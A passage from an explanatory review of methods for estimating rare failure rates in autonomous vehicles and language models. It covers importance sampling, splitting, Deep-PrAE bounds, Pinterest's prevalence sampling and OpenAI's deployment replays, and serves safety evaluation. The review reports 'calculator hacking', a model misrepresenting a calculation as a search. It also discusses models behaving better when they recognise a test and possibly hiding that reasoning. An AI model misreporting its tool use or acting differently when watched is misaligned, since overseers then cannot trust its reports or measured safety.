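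Every weight contains p(x), the probability of a case in real use, so an error in p carries into the result. Suppose long tasks make up 10% of the invented agent's real work instead of 5%. The true failure rate is then 1.8%, and more tests would not correct the tester's estimate of 1%. Once someone discovers the error, the tester can get the right answer by changing the weights to 0.2 and 1.8, without rerunning any of the 1,000 tests.

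For vehicles, the most important part of p, the rare behavior that leads to crashes, is the hardest to measure. Sarkar and Czarnecki point out that driving data contain mostly typical behavior and may leave out this rare behavior. Moss and colleagues warn that their estimate for the runway detector depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches, which they chose by hand and would prefer to learn from flight records. The simulator may also be wrong about what happens in a given case, and importance weights cannot correct that. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a selection of the safe cases and comparing the results with the simulation.

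Warner and colleagues use p to describe the largest sensor errors that a safety requirement allows, which grow with distance, so they don't have to measure real errors. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This seems reasonable for errors that vary randomly from moment to moment, but it is less clear for a small error that is always in the same direction, which may cause more planning mistakes than a larger error that averages out.

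### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues propose Deep-PrAE, which estimates an upper bound on the failure rate, rather than the rate itself, to guard against missed failures. The method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making a dangerous case more extreme in any respect never makes it safe. Any case milder in every respect than a known safe case is therefore also safe.

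In the first stage, the tester collects safe and failing cases with any search method and trains a neural network to separate them. The tester then lowers the network's threshold for predicting failure until every case it classifies as safe is provably safe under the assumption. The network classifies all other cases as failures, so the predicted failure region contains every true failure, including kinds that the search never found.

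In the second stage, importance sampling estimates the probability of this enlarged region. An optimization program finds all the region's dominating points, each the most likely failure in its part of the region, and the proposal is a mixture with one component for each point. A missing component caused the error with the gusts. Here the program can find every dominating point because it searches a network with a known formula instead of a car whose formula is unknown.

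Under the certificate, the result has at most a chosen probability δ of falling below the true rate μ by more than a fraction ε of μ. The number of runs grows only as a power of log(1/μ). When the rate falls from one in a million to one in a million million, that logarithm doubles, whereas plain testing would need a million times as many runs.

In an artificial example with two dominating points, a cross-entropy method with one component underestimated the rate by about 50%, although its estimated error was below 5%. Splitting underestimated it by 30% to 40%. The bounds from Deep-PrAE contained the true rate, even though its first stage used samples from the same one-component method. A cross-entropy method with two components was also accurate, but a tester would have to know that two were needed. In a random-walk example, Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true rate.

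In the driving test, a car followed another whose driver changed speed at random 15 times in a minute. Checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, while plain sampling would have taken an estimated 3.7 months. A simpler version of the method, which uses the proven-safe region directly without a network, produced 5,644 dominating points instead of 42, and its bounds were much looser.

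The certificate requires that the tester know the distribution of the inputs, that extreme inputs become rare fast enough, and that the inputs fully determine whether the car fails. It also requires monotonicity, which is the most doubtful condition. For the following car, Arief and colleagues plotted five of the 15 inputs, two at a time, which supports monotonicity but doesn't prove it. Monotonicity may not hold in other traffic. In the pedestrian test by Delecki and colleagues, some of the dangerous pedestrians slowed down, which kept them in front of the car for longer. A faster pedestrian may get across safely, and a much slower one may never reach the car's path, so neither a higher nor a lower speed is always more dangerous. Without monotonicity, the upper bound may be too low, and the tester again has no warning.

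### Training a failure model on the failures found

Searching for failures also provides examples of failure, which a failure model usually lacks. The evenly split test of the invented agent finds 81 failures in 1,000 tasks instead of ten. Like rebalancing, it makes failures look too common. A failure model that ignored task length would therefore learn a failure rate of 8.1% for every task, and the agent would ask about all of them.

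A model that does use task length would learn the correct 16% and 0.21% from the same data, because the tester chose the tasks by length alone. For the same reason, the surrogate for the runway detector needs no correction. The search chose cases by angle and distance, the same two inputs the surrogate uses to predict failure, so the surrogate can be accurate even though 57% of its examples are failures.

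Weights become necessary when the search uses information that the failure model lacks. Suppose 100 of the 9,500 ordinary tasks involve a damaged file, and all 20 failures on ordinary tasks are among those 100. Only the tester, not the agent, can detect the damage beforehand. The tester runs 500 ordinary tasks, half of them with damaged files, and sees 50 failures. A failure model trained on these results without weights estimates the risk of every ordinary task at 10%, and the agent again asks about everything.

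The remedy is to multiply each task's contribution to the training loss by its importance weight. Damaged files occur in 1.05% of ordinary tasks but in 50% of the sample, so each task with damaged files gets a weight of 0.021 and every other task gets a weight of 1.98. The 50 failures then have a total weight of 1.05 out of 500, which gives the correct failure rate of 0.21%.

The truck's collisions need the same treatment, since the truck cannot detect the errors in its own perception. A failure model trained on the AST runs without weights would predict a collision at nearly every cut-in. With weights, it could learn the right rate for the collision pattern that AST found, but it would treat any other pattern as safe.

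## Estimating rare failures of language models

Language models are harder to test than vehicles, where a tester can describe a lane change with a few numbers and easily tell whether the car crashed. A language model's input is a string of tokens (words and word fragments), so a tester cannot move smoothly from a safe prompt toward a dangerous one. Importance weights over prompts require the probability that a user will type a given prompt, which nobody knows. Testers often use another language model to classify answers as failures, and its false alarms can outnumber the real failures.

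### Three probabilities

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Let R(x) be the probability that an answer to request x is a failure. Testers may want to know any of these:

- the failure rate over inputs, which is the average of R(x) over the requests that users make
- the failure rate over repeated answers to one request, which is R(x) itself
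- the worst case among n uses, which is the largest R(x) among n requests.

The invented agent fails 16% of its long tasks. This could be because each of the 500 long tasks fails on 16% of attempts, or because 80 of them always fail and the others never do. In the first case, a second attempt usually works, and all long tasks are equally risky. In the second, retrying a failed task never helps, and the worst tasks have a 100% failure rate.

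Small risks also accumulate over many requests. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

### Searching inputs or extrapolating from activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the failure rate over inputs in a simplified setting they call low probability estimation. A "failure" occurred when the model produced one particular token next. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so only the input was random. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and fragments of Python code. Because they drew each input token independently, they knew the exact probability of every input.

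For each model and kind of text, they ran 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often each token appeared. They then picked 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so with plain sampling a given one of these tokens would usually not appear even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, with proposals that favor the target token. The simpler one changes the probability of each input token separately:

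new probability ∝ old probability × exp(average effect on the target's score / T),

where a smaller T favors helpful tokens more strongly. This method can miss cases where two input tokens matter only in combination. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score.

The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's activations without having to find an input that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme for one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs has about 6.5 extreme values of each part and probably no input with both. The 4.3 billion combinations include about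 43 with both, which gives an estimated rate of one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may still tend to be extreme together, which would make it too low. The last method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate q of a true rate p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than QLD, and the bell curve method was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. The simpler importance sampling method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

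They still see a role for extrapolation. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is practically impossible, so importance sampling fails, but treating the codes as random immediately gives the right probability for that code. Extrapolation might also help developers train models to fail less often without first finding inputs that cause failures.

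### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs:

1. Record the final activations for a sample of inputs, rescale them, and fit a distribution with heavy tails, meaning one that makes extreme values fairly common.
2. Score each activation by how far the target token is ahead of its strongest competitor. A score of zero or more means that the model outputs the target.
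3. Keep the activations with the highest scores, copy them, and move the copies by small random steps that follow the fitted distribution. Reject any step that falls below the current level.
4. Raise the level and repeat until the score reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each level.

They tested this on the same benchmark but with a different error measure. Wu and Hilton's measure is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which a real tester would not know. The new measure stays finite at zero, and the tester can choose how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

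The ranking of the methods depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, QLD beat splitting because QLD tends to estimate too high.

The splitting method's accuracy depends on the fitted distribution. In tuning tests, its error was typically about five times as large with a bell curve as with a heavy-tailed distribution. The sampler may also reach activations that no text could produce. The reference rates are uncertain too, since a token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. Parulekar and Liu describe the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate. Neither study tested models with more than four layers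 or failures longer than one token.

### Estimating without samples

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of the activations at each layer. It tracks the means, covariances and sometimes higher cumulants, which describe departures from a bell curve.

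For a network with n units per layer, the fastest version of the method provably reaches a given high accuracy in about 1/n of the time that sampling takes, ignoring constant factors. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method's mean squared error was sometimes less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computing. The method's advantage grew as events became rarer. Developers could also train a network directly to lower the estimated probability of a bad output.

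However, these networks had random weights and took independent, normally distributed numbers as input. A language model has trained weights and takes text as input, so its activations may be much harder to summarize in this way.

### Rates for artificial prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applied splitting to full-size models, using only prompts and answers. Its method, RareTrap, uses a small language model's internal representation of its vocabulary to turn 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens. The failures studied were answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that were almost entirely repetition. RareTrap keeps the random numbers behind the worst tenth of answers, varies them slightly to make new prompts, and repeats this until it reaches the failure threshold.

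With 1,900 prompts, RareTrap estimated that GPT-5.4 gives an overlong answer 1.3% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it used 3,700 prompts and estimated a rate of 0.03%. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so that estimate reflects the filter as well as the model. RareTrap was also compared with plain sampling in four settings on open models, and its average estimate fell within the 95% interval each time.

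These rates are unlikely to match those in real use, because the prompts come from random numbers instead of users. Some estimates also depend heavily on which small model supplied the vocabulary. For one Nvidia model, the rate of overlong answers was 54.5% with one vocabulary and 0.9% with another. Comparisons between models can shift too. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 1.2 times the repetition rate of Qwen3.8 with one vocabulary and seven times with another, although the estimates are uncertain. Eshra and colleagues present their rates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates for real use.

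### Many answers to one request

A tester who holds the request fixed no longer needs to know how often users make it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, as judged by a language model. For the middle column, each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token.

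| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. But if false alarms were equally likely for every model, the result for Olmo would imply a rate of at most about two in 100,000 answers, which could explain only a small part of the result for Llama 3.1.

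Angell and colleagues avoid generating 10,000 answers by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results. They can compute each answer's exact probability under both versions, so the importance weight requires no assumptions about users. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

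The comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it cannot confirm the method's smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it was tested only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering.

The researchers also had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated risk of about one in a million, while its worst rewording had a risk of 19%. The failure rate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict the risk when many users phrase the same request differently.

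### Forecasting the worst of many uses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the largest risk R(x) among a much larger number of requests. Let R(n) be the risk that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions ln(−ln R(n)) is linear in ln n when n is large. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to larger n.

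Suppose the one-in-100 request has a risk of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 request has a risk of 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrank by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in rarity, the one-in-10,000 request has a risk of 10⁻⁴·⁵ and the one-in-100,000 request has a risk of about 0.04%. A small test could thus indicate danger before any harmful answer appeared.

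The forecast is sensitive to the riskiest few requests. If the one-in-1,000 risk in this example were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, a line through the two points would predict a risk of 1.1% for the one-in-100,000 request, 26 times as high as with 10⁻⁶. A fit to ten points is steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which requests happen to be in the test.

They tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the risks. Most of the tests measured the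 probability of one fixed answer or keyword rather than the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues developed their sampling method partly to replace this kind of measurement.

Angell and colleagues also made their own forecasts, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both parts, and the second part was only a little more than twice as large as the first.

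No curve can reveal a kind of failure that is absent from the test. Suppose one task in 50,000 is of a kind that the agent always fails. A test of 1,000 random tasks has a 98% chance of containing none of them, and in that case its ten riskiest tasks would not show this failure. In real use, 100,000 tasks would have an 86% chance of including at least one such failure.

### Measuring rare violations at Pinterest

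A company that records real use can sample from those records, so it doesn't have to invent inputs or estimate how common they are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Pinterest. It estimates what share of each day's views went to content that violated a given policy.

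An existing safety model first gives each item a risk score s. If the item had C views, its sampling weight is

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε).

Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so items with more views and higher scores are more likely to be sampled. The small floor ε gives every item some chance of being sampled, even if its score is close to zero. New items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median score.

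A language model then labels the sampled items. Let y be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and let p be the item's probability of selection in one draw, which is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The estimated share of violating views is

(sum of C × y / p) / (sum of C / p), over the sampled items.

Dividing by p corrects for sampling risky items more often. The safety model's scores are used only to choose which items to check, not to judge whether they violate the policy. If the scores get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but remains approximately unbiased. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the confidence interval widened by 63%.

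In three policy areas, samples drawn using the risk scores contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In another simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, which would otherwise take 3.4 times as many labels. But more violations do not always make the estimate more precise. Raising γ to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few items had very large importance weights.

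Labels from the language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Before using the model for a policy, Pinterest compares its labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and people continue to check a random part of the daily sample. False alarms are the main concern because violations are rare. Pinterest applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to the reported rate only if false alarms become a substantial part of it. When the measured rate suddenly changes, the system labels the same items again, and experts review the violations that had the most influence on the result.

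### Applying the design to an agent's logs

The same design could work for an agent's logs, with tasks as the items and the failure model's probabilities as the risk scores. C could be 1 for every task, or the loss that a failure would cause. Reviewers would need to know how each task ended, so the result would cover only the tasks the agent did alone.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 labels for the invented agent's 10,000 tasks and uses the length model's scores. The table compares four sampling weights, assuming the labels are correct.

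| Weight of each task | Share of labels on long tasks | Expected failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 5% | 10 | 0.31 points |
| Score, negligible floor | 80% | 128 | 0.32 points |
| Square root of score | 31% | 52 | 0.20 points |
| Score plus 0.01 | 42% | 69 | 0.21 points |

Weighting by the score finds 13 times as many failures as random sampling, but it doesn't make the estimated failure rate more precise. Neither did the cross-entropy method, which also chose 80% long tasks. Taking the square root of the score (γ = 1/2) finds fewer failures but gives a much better estimate. A floor of 0.01 works almost as well, because it amounts to drawing half the sample at random. A tester who wants examples for training may still prefer weighting by the score itself, which finds 128 failures.

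The size of the floor matters even more for failures the model does not predict. Suppose it scores 100 of the tasks at zero. With a floor of one in a million, 1,000 draws have only a 0.1% chance of including any of them, whereas with a floor of 0.01 they should include about five.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Logs describe the version of the agent that produced them, but developers want to know the failure rate of a new version before they release it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI estimates it:

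1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed, and keep everything that came before each message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Measure how often each known kind occurs, using a language-model judge with fixed instructions.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model.

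OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests a method for predicting how often a model will misbehave after release. The researchers made predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also tested it on data from earlier releases. The paper reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. Where misbehavior rates had changed by at least half and a comparison was possible, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13.

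Assuming that rates would not change was a stronger baseline. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat this baseline for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and their average score was no better. Their advantage was clearer for the kinds that developers most need to know about, those whose rates changed by at least half. There were 11 such kinds, and the replays had the smaller error for eight of them.

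The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay system and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold.

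Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions affect files and websites. OpenAI replayed 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using another language model to imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, a separate model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

These tests compare the judge's labels before release with the same judge's labels afterwards. If the judge misses half of all failures both times, the forecast can look perfect even though the true rate is twice the forecast rate. The method also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages and still relies on adversarial testing for rarer failures.

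Outside testers usually cannot access private conversations. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. Public conversations may be good enough to show which failures are common, but less reliable for deciding whether a rate is just above or just below a threshold.

### Models that recognize a test

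A model may behave better when it detects that someone is testing it. Suppose the invented agent fails 16% of long tasks in real use but only 2% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90% of the test tasks, the measured failure rate is 3.4%, below the 5% threshold for asking. Importance weights would not help, because the agent behaves differently on the same kind of task when it recognizes a test.

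Models are less likely to recognize a test when its inputs are realistic. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the tasks in some traditional evaluations. The similar rates for real and replayed conversations are reassuring, but they measure only what the model reports when asked. OpenAI also looked for signs of test awareness in the model's written reasoning and again found similar rates in real and replayed conversations. This check could miss a model that hid such thoughts.

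### When an update makes an estimate out of date

Every estimate applies to one version of a model and one period of use. An update can introduce new failures, as with calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and users may bring different tasks to a more capable model. Williams and colleagues found that basing estimates on the most recent conversations reduces the error caused by changes in use.

Rerunning only the tasks that the old version failed saves labels, but it can make the new version look better than it is. If every long task has a 16% chance of failing on each attempt, rerunning the 80 that failed would produce about 13 failures even if the agent had not changed, and it would seem to have fixed 84% of its failures on long tasks. This test also can't reveal new failures on tasks that the old version completed. The tester needs a fresh sample that includes earlier successes, or at least a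 second run of the old version on the same tasks for comparison.

An update to the judge can also change the measured failure rate even when the agent has not changed, especially if the new judge raises more false alarms. Pinterest uses fixed versions of its labeling model when it can and checks new versions against expert-labeled cases. It also relabels some old content after a policy changes to compare rates from before and after.
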